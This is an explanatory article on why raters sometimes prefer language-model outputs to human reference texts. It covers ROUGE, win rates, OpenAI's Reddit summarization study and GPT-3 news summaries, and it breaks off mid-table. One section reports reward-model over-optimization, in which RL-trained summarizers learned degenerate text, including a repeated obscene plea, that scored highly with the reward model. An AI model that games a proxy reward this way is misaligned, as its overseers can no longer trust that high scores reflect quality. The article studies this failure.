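# When raters prefer model outputs to human-written reference texts

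## What a reference text is and what it means to be preferred to one

In research on machine-written language, a reference text is a text that a person wrote for a task and that researchers use as the standard for other attempts at the same task. For a news article, the reference might be a human-written summary or translation. For a long time few people questioned this practice, because programs plainly wrote worse than people did. From about 2020 that was no longer reliably true, and raters, the people recruited to score or compare texts, began to choose the output of language models (programs that produce text by predicting which words come next) over the reference texts. How to interpret such a choice depends on where the human text came from and what the raters had to decide, and both vary more than the headline results suggest.

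### Three jobs for the same text

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly score outputs with programs that compare them to a reference text. These programs use reference-based metrics, which measure how similar an output is to the reference. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that the two share, and BLEU does much the same for translations. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying assumption that more similarity means better output. A word-for-word copy of the reference therefore gets the highest possible score, and a summary that picks better facts than the reference loses points because those facts are different.

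References also cost money to produce, and for open conversation it isn't obvious what one would look like, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) note in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. Reference-free metrics avoid these problems by scoring an output from the source alone, which also allows an output to score higher than the human reference. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) reports that on one German-to-English test set, only one translation system scored below the human reference on Prism-src, a metric that uses one translation model to grade others. The paper attributes this to such metrics favouring text that resembles their own output. That is plausible, since models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. But the paper also openly assumes that a good metric should rank human text highest because it is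 very likely better. If raters also prefer the model's text, a high score for a model is not enough to show that the metric is flawed.

The same human text often serves as a demonstration, a response for a model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to assign high probability to human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score highly according to a second model trained on human preferences.

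Finally, the reference stands in for human ability. Researchers score the references alongside the systems, and readers take the references' score as "human level". Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, found that one set of weak references caused problems in all three uses. Automatic scores computed from them tracked human judgment poorly, models that learned from them wrote worse summaries, and anyone who took them for human performance underestimated people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021), which deals with models that sort items into categories, points out that researchers who treat human annotations as the truth implicitly assume that humans are better than any model trained on those annotations.

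### Where the human text comes from

The cheapest references are existing texts found on the web. CNN/DM, a standard collection for news summarisation, uses as summaries the bullet-point highlights that CNN and the Daily Mail ran alongside their articles. Those highlights were not written to stand alone. In one that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, for an article about an expensive handbag, the brand name, Hermès, appears only in the last sentence. Found references sometimes ranked below model outputs even before 2020. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), crowd workers compared sentences describing the facts in a table, and the references, which came from Wikipedia, ranked below the output of a neural network called PG-Net.

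Researchers can instead pay crowd workers, people who take small tasks through an online marketplace. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) examined such translations, including some supplied through translation agencies, and found some of them remarkably poor. Many workers seemed to have only a rudimentary grasp of one of the two languages. Often they had run the text through an online translation program and perhaps tidied up the result, so the human reference texts were partly machine output.

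Commissioning professionals costs more. Zhang and colleagues hired freelance writers through Upwork to write new summaries for 100 of the news articles. The freelancer who got the handbag story began the summary with the name Hermès.

Comparisons involving celebrated authors' published work are easy to misdescribe. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used 50 famous authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, and trained models on the books of 30 living authors. When readers judged style, they saw a passage by the famous author as the standard. The human text competing with the model's was an imitation by a writer at an American creative-writing programme, who was paid $75 an excerpt. A reader who chose the model's imitation of Han Kang therefore preferred it to another writer's imitation, not to Han Kang's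 own work.

### How raters give a verdict

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent papers from language-technology conferences to see how researchers collect human judgments of longer texts. Yes-or-no questions were the most common format (26% of papers). Pairwise choice, where the rater picks one of two texts, and the Likert scale, typically a rating from 1 to 5, each appeared in 22%. Other numerical scales appeared in 21%, and ranking, where the rater puts several texts in order, appeared in 3%.

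The evaluation format can change which writer raters appear to prefer. With a rating scale, raters score each text separately and researchers compare the average scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that this can reverse a rater's real preference. Suppose a rater privately values two texts by writer A at 2.0 and 4.0 and two by writer B at 2.1 and 3.1, but rounds each value up to the next whole point when rating. The rater's private values average 3.0 for A and 2.6 for B. The recorded ratings are 2 and 4 for A and 3 and 4 for B, so A averages 3.0 and B averages 3.5.

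They also ran the comparison with 90 crowd workers, who read short stories by humans and by versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, without knowing that one of the five "systems" was human. On a 5-point scale, the workers rated the largest GPT-3 about 0.4 points above the human writers. The researchers then asked the same workers how likely it was that one source was the better *writer*. On average, the workers gave the humans a 54% chance, which was not significantly different from 50%. The 0.4-point gap was significant only by a lenient threshold, so this is weak evidence that either was better, but good evidence that the result depends on which question raters are asked.

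A weakness of pairwise choice is that it records which text a rater preferred but not by how much. A model whose text is slightly better than the reference in 60 of 100 pairs and gibberish in the other 40 would still be preferred in most pairs.

Raters may compare texts blind, without being told who wrote them, or with labels that name an author, correctly or not. Any change in ratings caused by the labels is the label effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept their readers blind and shuffled the order of the excerpts. They acknowledge that this design cannot show whether readers would have the same preferences if they were told who or what wrote each excerpt.

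### Win rates and odds ratios

A source's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons in which raters prefer its text. If raters choose the model's text in 60 of 100 pairs, the model's win rate is 60%. A win rate of 50% would mean no overall preference.

Ties make win rates harder to interpret. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), raters compared 183 pairs of questions written by two models trained with different methods. They preferred the newer method's question in 81 pairs, preferred the older method's in 42, and called 60 a tie. The newer method's win rate is 44% if ties count as failures to win, 61% if each tie counts as half a win, and 66% if ties are dropped. None of these is wrong, but when a paper reports only one, the win rate readers see reflects a choice about how to count ties.

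Odds are wins divided by losses, so 60 wins in 100 make odds of 60/40, or 1.5. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so its meaning depends on which two are used. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that readers pick the model's excerpt by the odds that they pick the human one. In a forced choice, the second odds are the reciprocal of the first (40/60, or about 0.67), so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which in this example is 1.5² = 2.25.

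| Model's wins in 100 pairs | Odds (wins ÷ losses) | Odds ratio, model against human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 75 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

For example, the paper reports an odds ratio of 8.16 with a predicted win rate of 74%, but reading 8.16 as plain odds would give 89%. An odds ratio of 0.13 from the same study corresponds to roughly 26 or 27 model wins in 100. The model still clearly loses, but by much less than it would if 0.13 were plain odds.

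Other studies compare two separate sets of trials, which involves no squaring. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports that readers labelled poems as human-written 54% of the time when a person had written them and 52% of the time when a model had. The odds are 1.17 and 1.08, and their ratio is 1.08, where 1 would mean no difference.

### Telling apart, preferring, being as good

The poetry figures show that these readers could barely tell which poems a machine had written. They don't show which poems the readers liked, let alone which were better. Indistinguishability, preference and parity are separate claims, though people often confuse them.

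For example, raters might compare a journalist's and a model's summaries of a newspaper report that a town council will close two of its five libraries in June.

- The model's summary sounds just like a journalist, and raters can only guess at who wrote it. But it leaves out how many libraries will close, so they pick the other one, and on content they're right to. This is indistinguishability alone.
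- The model's summary has a glossy style that everyone recognises as a machine's. Raters like it better anyway. It also says the closures come in July, which nobody notices because nobody has read the report. This is preference alone.
- The model's summary contains every important fact and no false ones, and an editor who checks both texts against the report finds them equally accurate and complete. Raters spot the machine at once and can't stand its prose. This is parity alone, at least by the editor's measure.

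*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) reports that clinicians attributed 14.7% of the case descriptions from one generation method to an AI, but it warns against reading this as "85% are indistinguishable from human-written". The study recorded only yes-or-no attributions, so "probably AI but unsure" counted the same as certainty. Showing that the descriptions are indistinguishable would also require knowing how often the same clinicians attribute descriptions written by a colleague to an AI.

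Parity is the claim with a formal definition. Hassan and colleagues say that a translation system has reached it when the quality scores people give its output show no statistically significant difference from those they give the corresponding human translations. They call such output "indistinguishable", referring to its scores. A system can meet this definition without beating human translators or producing error-free translations.

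### From a choice to a claim of superiority

Suppose twenty crowd workers prefer a model's summaries to CNN's bullet points in 70% of pairs. Inferring from this that models write better than people takes several steps, each with its own assumption.

The claim that readers in general prefer the model's summaries assumes that others would choose as these twenty did. That is a strong assumption when the raters hardly agree among themselves. When Chakrabarty and colleagues asked college-educated general readers to judge writing quality, agreement was about 0.1, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. Often nobody can check which readers the raters resemble, since 29% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed give no demographic information about their raters.

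The claim also assumes that the researchers asked about the quality that matters, since the workers answered only the question they were given. Hassan and colleagues had raters mark on a slider, from 0 to 100, how accurately a translation conveyed the meaning of its source, so the scores didn't measure elegance. In the summarisation part of *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, workers didn't have time to read the articles, so the researchers asked which of two model summaries was closer in meaning to the reference. The workers' answers therefore couldn't show that a model's summary was better than the reference.

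A preference for a model's summaries over CNN's bullets shows that the model summarises better than people only if the bullets show how well people can summarise when they try. Zhang and colleagues deny that the bullets show this, because heuristics collected them from web pages and no writer was attempting the summarisation task.

A further assumption is that raters can see the qualities that matter. A rater who hasn't read the article won't mark a summary down for an invented date. In fiction, Chakrabarty and colleagues used excerpts of at most 450 words. They argue, reasonably, that a longer work has to sustain the voice and quality it shows at that length. They also concede that models at the time could not hold a plot together over thousands of words, which a reader could not discover from a 450-word excerpt.

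The last assumption is that the writers in the comparison can stand for people in general. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that models had overtaken humans on tests of language understanding and judged the claims inadequately grounded. It asks researchers to report how many people did each item, what training and instructions they had, and how far apart the best and worst of them were. Whether a system surpasses humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. Hassan and colleagues found their system level with professional translators and significantly better than crowd workers without professional training.

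## Reddit post summaries, 2020: a model trained on preferences beats the summaries it first imitated

In September 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that raters preferred a language model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own summaries in about 70% of pairs. The model first learned to imitate the human summaries, then surpassed them through further training on raters' choices.

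### What the Reddit users wrote

People who write a long post on Reddit often add a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a line or two for readers who won't read the whole post. *Webis-TLDR-17* (Syed, Völske and colleagues, 2017) collects about 4 million posts with such summaries, written between 2006 and 2016. Nobody had commissioned the summaries, and the people who wrote them didn't know they would be used as reference texts.

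The OpenAI team filtered the collection heavily, dropping duplicates, posts from forums that a general reader wouldn't understand, and posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships. The discarded summaries later scored worse on the team's own measure of quality than the ones it kept, so the human summaries used for comparison were somewhat better than a random Reddit TL;DR.

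The posters' TL;DRs were still casual. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* shows a post by a 28-year-old surfer and snowboarder in San Jose who does flips off bridges and wonders whether he is too old to start gymnastics. His TL;DR gives his age and asks whether it's too late to be a "gymnaste". That conveys his question, but a reader who saw only the TL;DR would miss that he is already very athletic, which is surely relevant to the answer.

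### An earlier attempt, and raters who rewarded copying

OpenAI had tried something similar the year before. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 on 60,000 human choices for each of two collections, the Reddit posts and the CNN/DM news articles. They tested the models on 1,024 texts from each collection, and the majority of three raters decided each comparison. One of the methods compared was a rule that copies the first three sentences of the text.

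| Comparison | Reddit posts | CNN/DM news |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model beats the reference | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences beat the reference | 97% | 89% |
| Preference-trained model beats the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Preference-trained model beats a supervised model | 97% | 80% |

The model's summaries beat the human-written ones 96% of the time, but the copying rule did slightly better. The model had also learned to copy, taking 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit and 98% on news, though it skipped greetings and other preamble.

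Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. When they checked 30 summaries from each collection themselves, the copying model made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news ones, against 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which paraphrased and often got names wrong. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. But accuracy can't explain why raters disliked the human references so much. The researchers suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the text, because that check is quick.

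The agreement figures fit that suspicion. When picking the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a rater agreed less than half the time (the paper gives 46% in one place and 38% in another). Guessing would give 25%. The raters had fairly consistent preferences, and the model had learned to produce summaries that matched them.

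For the 2020 study, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat, held video calls with individual raters and tracked how often their choices matched the team's own. On pairs of summaries, where guessing would give 50% agreement, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also report that simple copying now did badly on the Reddit posts. Filtering had changed the references too, but that alone is unlikely to explain the fall from the earlier 97% win rate for copied sentences. A new set of raters with better instructions probably accounts for much of it.

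### The training, step by step

The researchers started with a pretrained model in the style of GPT-3. They first fine-tuned it on the filtered posts, using the posters' own TL;DRs as demonstrations. This produced the supervised model, written as $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ in the formulas below.

Next, the team gathered about 65,000 comparisons. In each one, a rater read a post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. Some of the summaries came from models and some from the Reddit users who wrote the posts.

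They then trained a reward model to predict the choices. It is a copy of the supervised model with an added output that turns a post and a summary into a single number. Training minimises this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_i) - r_\theta(x, y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ is the index (0 or 1) of the one the rater chose, so $y_i$ is the winner and $y_{1-i}$ the loser. $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for a summary, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of comparisons $D$. If the winner scores 1 point more than the loser, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 73% and the loss is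 0.31. If it scores 1 point less, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. The team set it at the average score of the reference summaries.

The last step is reinforcement learning. A second copy of the supervised model writes a summary of a post and receives a reward, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts it to make high-reward summaries more likely. The reward is

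$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, writes summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the supervised model writes it. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a summary that is 1,000 times as likely as it was under the supervised model loses about 0.7 points. Averaged over the model's own summaries, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the model's summaries varied and close to the kind of text in the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

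This research covered one narrow task. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) already listed general assistants among the systems trained with such reward models, and training on human preferences after supervised fine-tuning has since become standard for chat models.

### Who won, and how much length had to do with it

In the main test, raters compared each model's summaries with the TL;DRs that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Raters preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model about ten times its size 43% of the time. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback, the figure was 70%.

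Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to the TL;DRs 43% of the time. That model had only imitated the TL;DRs, and coming close to their level but staying below it is roughly what one would expect of a good imitator. The extra training gave the smaller model information about what raters wanted from a summary, which wasn't in the TL;DRs.

Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write right up to the length limit, while the human summaries ranged from 24 to 48 tokens. A longer summary can include more of the post, so this is partly a real improvement. But some human summaries lost comparisons because they were brief, as a TL;DR is supposed to be.

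To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from which sources wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting the logarithm to zero estimates how often each source would win if the summaries were equally long. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 70% to 65%. That removes a quarter of its lead over an even split, but raters would still choose it almost twice as often as the TL;DR. The smaller model also lost about five points, which leaves it near 56%.

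Length mattered more in later work on other tasks. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested RLHF in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised models. The Reddit study's 48-token limit probably reduced this effect somewhat by leaving little room for padding. Raters in that study still favored longer summaries, and the reward model favored them more strongly. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human raters.

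### Separate scores, and a move to news

A rater's choice between summaries doesn't show why one won, so the team also had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. Coverage meant how much of the post's important information the summary included, accuracy meant whether the post supported what the summary stated, and coherence meant how easy the summary was to read on its own. The feedback-trained models beat the supervised ones on all three, with the largest gain in coverage.

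Raters also scored each summary overall, giving a perfect 7 to 45% of the larger feedback-trained model's summaries, 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from the supervised model of the same size. They therefore found fault with more than three quarters of the human texts and over half of the winning model's. OpenAI acknowledges that some of that model's summaries were still inaccurate.

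The researchers then had the models summarize CNN/DM news articles without further training. The larger model scored almost as well as a model of the same size trained on the news references, and its summaries were about half as long. This suggests the models had learned more than tricks for pleasing raters of Reddit summaries.

Whether the model beat the human-written news references depends on whether length is controlled for. The paper's abstract describes the model's summaries as nearly as good as the references, while OpenAI reports that they rate higher after controlling for length. Both findings come from the same ratings. The correction lowered the model's relative ratings on Reddit, where its summaries were longer than the references, and raised them on news, where its summaries were shorter. The news correction is less reliable because the model's summaries and the references hardly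 overlapped in length, so the regression had to estimate scores for lengths the model seldom wrote. The news references were also not hard to beat, since raters preferred an article's first three sentences to the bullet points that served as its summary.

The study also tested how well ROUGE predicts raters' choices. Raters preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score in only about 57% of pairs from supervised models, and in about 50% of pairs from the feedback-trained model, which is no better than chance. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar failure in 2019, when the supervised model scored higher on ROUGE in both collections but raters preferred the preference-trained model's summaries in the great majority of comparisons. A metric that measures similarity to the TL;DRs is of little use for ranking summaries that raters like better than the TL;DRs.

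### Optimizing until the summaries get worse

During training, the reward model scores summaries in place of the raters, because people could not score a million of them. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how far a model could raise that score before it stopped reflecting raters' preferences. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained a series of models with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the supervised model they started from, and had raters compare each one's summaries with the references.

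With light optimization against the reward model, raters preferred the summaries to the supervised model's. With more optimization, the reward model predicted ever higher preference, but the raters' actual preference fell behind the predictions and then dropped, so higher scores eventually went with worse summaries. OpenAI notes that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of the human references. Past that point, the reward model was scoring texts with few or no human counterparts.

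The over-optimized summaries are terrible. For the would-be gymnast, the model wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", continued in the same style and finished with an obscene plea to change "this policy". Many of its summaries of unrelated posts end with nearly the same plea. No rater asked for such phrases, but the reward model happened to give them high scores, so reinforcement learning trained the model to produce them.

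Researchers call this over-optimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human ratings are too expensive to map the effect in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model whose scores they defined as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold one, optimized language models against these, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning it followed

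$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty above). The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the true score rises until the KL divergence reaches about 7, and by about 55 the model is no better than when it started.

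Random error in the reward model alone wouldn't produce this shape. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for higher scores then raises quality half as much as it raises the score, because the rest of the gain is noise, but it never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that a decline requires either a different kind of noise or some other failure. The gymnast's summary suggests one possible cause, which is that the reward model badly overrates some texts unlike anything in its training comparisons.

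In the 2022 study, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It limited how far the model drifted but didn't yield better text for a given amount of drift, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. How much the extra comparisons help is still unsettled, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for it.

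Later methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the win rate against human-written answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rates followed the same formula, and correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

A high preference rate predicted by the reward model may accompany text that no human would choose, so only fresh human judgments count. But those judgments are also only a proxy for summary quality. The over-optimization experiment checks the reward model against the raters' judgments, which it treats as correct. Human judgments can mislead too. In the 2019 study, human raters preferred the model's output in 96% of comparisons, but that rate mostly reflected a shortcut they took.

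### What it takes to beat a TL;DR

The 2020 raters were much better, and their agreement with the researchers is good evidence that they weren't all following a similar shortcut. The result still calls for some caution because the model, unlike the Reddit authors, was trained on the preferences of the same pool of contractors who later judged it. Ziegler and colleagues had called this arrangement "perilous" because it shows that a model has learned to satisfy its raters, but not whether those raters value the right things.

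The Reddit users also wrote their summaries for a different purpose. The researchers judged a summary by how well it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. A TL;DR appears on the same page as the post and its title, so its writer can leave out anything the title already gives, or turn the summary into a joke. Raters who marked down such a summary were applying the study's standard correctly, but the Reddit user hadn't been writing to meet it.

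OpenAI itself said that its models had probably not reached human-level performance, because people can write better summaries than either the TL;DRs or the news references. A stronger test would have compared the model with people who had the raters' instructions, the same length limit and an incentive to write well.

The study also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training method. The feedback-trained model benefited from thousands of hours of careful work by paid raters, while the supervised model learned from summaries Reddit users had casually written. Stiennon and colleagues say a fair comparison would have meant putting similar effort into high-quality demonstrations and fine-tuning on those, which they couldn't afford. Their result therefore shows that preference training beats imitating casual summaries, but leaves open how well a model would do by imitating good ones.

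## GPT-3 news summaries, 2022: readers and overlap scores disagree

OpenAI's 2020 model beat its references only after training on tens of thousands of human comparisons, but GPT-3 wrote news summaries that readers liked from an instruction alone. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked readers to choose among three machine-written summaries of the same article. Readers chose GPT-3's most often, even though it scored lowest of the three on ROUGE, the standard measure of overlap with a human reference.

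### What the readers chose

GPT-3 received the article and a short instruction, but no sample summaries. BRIO was a conventional system, fine-tuned on a large collection of news articles and their reference summaries. T0 was an intermediate case, trained to follow written instructions for many tasks, including news summarisation.

Goyal and colleagues used 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from 2022, too recent to be in the standard collections. For each set, they recruited 60 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to pick the best and worst of the three summaries. The table gives the share of articles on which most raters picked each system. Because of ties, the "best" columns add up to slightly more than 100%.

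| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

Raters put BRIO's summaries of the BBC articles last more than half the time, even though the model had been trained on summaries by BBC journalists.

ROUGE scores were higher for BRIO than for GPT-3, the opposite of readers' preferences. One variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. On 500 older test articles from each collection, BRIO scored about 31 out of 100 for CNN, 39 for the Daily Mail and 41 for the BBC, while GPT-3 scored about 25, 28 and 21. For BBC material, readers liked BRIO least and GPT-3 best, but BRIO scored about twice as high.

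The reader ratings and ROUGE scores came from different sets of articles, which weakens the contrast a little. More importantly, the readers never saw the human references, so the study can't show that anyone prefers GPT-3's summaries to a journalist's. It does show that readers can prefer a system whose summaries resemble the references less. The disagreement could be due to flaws in how ROUGE measures overlap, in the references, or in both.

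### ROUGE by hand

ROUGE-1 counts single words. Let $m$ be the number of words that the output shares with the reference, where a repeated word counts only as often as it appears in both. Let $c$ be the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Precision is the share of the output's words that match, recall is the share of the reference's words that the output covers, and the usual score, F1, combines the two:

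$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

If the eight-word reference is "The council rejected the stadium plan on Tuesday", the correct six-word paraphrase "Councillors voted down the proposed stadium" scores 4/14, or about 0.29, because only "the" and "stadium" match. The false summary "The council approved the stadium plan on Tuesday" shares seven of its eight words with the reference and scores 14/16, or 0.875.

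The paraphrase does leave out the day, a small omission, but adding "on Tuesday" only raises its score to 0.5, still far below the false sentence's. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, also ranks the false sentence higher, at 0.71 against zero for the original paraphrase.

Real summaries with serious errors, not just made-up ones, can also score well on ROUGE. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reproduces five machine summaries of an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One gets his first name, his party and the outcome wrong, calling him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and saying he has been elected mayor. Its ROUGE-1 score is 45.7 out of 100, well above the 38.4 that the best of the five models averaged over 500 articles. The most accurate of the five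 summaries did get the highest score, 66.7.

### Glued bullet points and missing first sentences

CNN/DM began as a question-answering test, and researchers later adapted it for summarisation by joining each article's highlights into a reference summary. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) reprints some of these references. One, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with a pointer to another article and "click here for the latest manchester united news". Another opens with "the incident occurred on april 7 north of poland" but does not identify the incident.

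Fabbri and colleagues asked three people who had written research on summarisation to rate summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supported the sentences), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content).

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
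|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Article's first three sentences | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned on these same references, outscored them on every quality, whereas the Reddit model that had only imitated its references scored a little below them. A likely reason is that BART couldn't use the article to predict most of the junk in the references. The links and teasers came from the web page, but nearly all the highlights name the main people and events, so a model can learn to do the same.

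The expert scores are open to question. The three experts agreed only moderately at first, and in a second round they could see each other's scores while correcting their own. Crowd workers also rated the same summaries, and their scores didn't correlate with the experts' at all. They gave the summary with the unexplained incident 4.0 for coherence, while the experts gave it 2.0. In this case, a reader can check who was right by reading the summary.

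XSum has a different problem, which is that its references often contain facts missing from the text the models receive. The dataset contains 226,711 BBC articles, and the reference for each is its opening sentence, which a journalist wrote to introduce the story. A system has to recover that sentence from the rest of the article. The Goldsmith article, as the models received it, begins by mentioning an unnamed MP for Richmond Park. The journalist's summary places the election in 2016, but the text the models received doesn't include the year.

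The journalist who wrote the summary knew the year, but a model trained on thousands of such article-summary pairs learns to include a year, a first name or a political party whether or not the article supplies one. Maynez and colleagues trained annotators to mark every passage that the article didn't support, and report such passages in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. Most were additions from outside the article rather than distortions of its content, and over 90% of the additions were false.

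Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, partly disagree. They find that much unsupported content is true, and argue that it can give readers useful background. The disagreement may come partly from differences between the systems studied, since Maynez and colleagues had found that pretrained models, which are trained on more text, made more additions that were correct. Either way, an XSum reference can be excellent journalism and still be a poor example for a system that is given only the article. GPT-3 hadn't been fine-tuned to imitate these opening sentences, and Goyal and colleagues report that its summaries were free of the factual problems typical of models trained on such datasets.

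### The ceiling argument

One objection to reference-based metrics applies even to references without such defects. If a score is highest when the output equals the reference, any better text must score lower. For example, the Falcao highlights have 54 words, 22 of them in two closing sentences that send readers to other pages. Removing those sentences plainly improves the summary but lowers its ROUGE-1 score from 1 to 2 × 32/(32 + 54), or 0.74.

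A summary that is better than the reference must score below a copy of the reference, but this doesn't explain much of the 2022 result. None of the three systems came close to copying, with ROUGE-L scores from about 21 to 41 out of 100, and a better summary can still outscore a worse one when neither is a copy.

Human writers don't score near 100 either. *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries of the same document against each other and found average ROUGE-L scores of 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 on three collections. The comparison is rough because the documents were different, but it suggests that a competent person would score much closer to GPT-3 than to BRIO. If so, the references were a bad target because BRIO led by learning how they were written, including details that nobody could get from the article.

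The argument also matters little when systems are bad. If one program writes garbled sentences about the wrong person and another writes plain sentences about the right person, the second will usually share more words with any sensible reference. Oliva and colleagues cite evidence that word-overlap metrics can identify poor systems but struggle to separate middling ones from good ones. The systems in *SummEval*, from 2017 to 2019, roughly fit this pattern. Experts rated the large pretrained models highest, and those models also scored highest on most metrics.

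The ROUGE-1 rankings already contained bad mistakes lower down. A system called Bottom-Up scored 41.2, and an article's first three sentences scored 39.9. But the experts rated the three sentences higher on all four qualities, with the largest gap on coherence (4.16 to 2.73).

### Better references, and more of them

Good references should make the ceiling on overlap scores less of a problem, because outputs have less room to improve on them. For example, Oliva and colleagues note that ROUGE-L tracked faithfulness ratings better when reference texts by freelance writers replaced those from CNN and the BBC.

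*References Matter* includes GUMSum, a collection with reference summaries that people wrote under detailed guidelines. It covers twelve genres and has five human summaries per document. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated these and four model summaries without knowing which ones people had written.

| Writer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
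| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |
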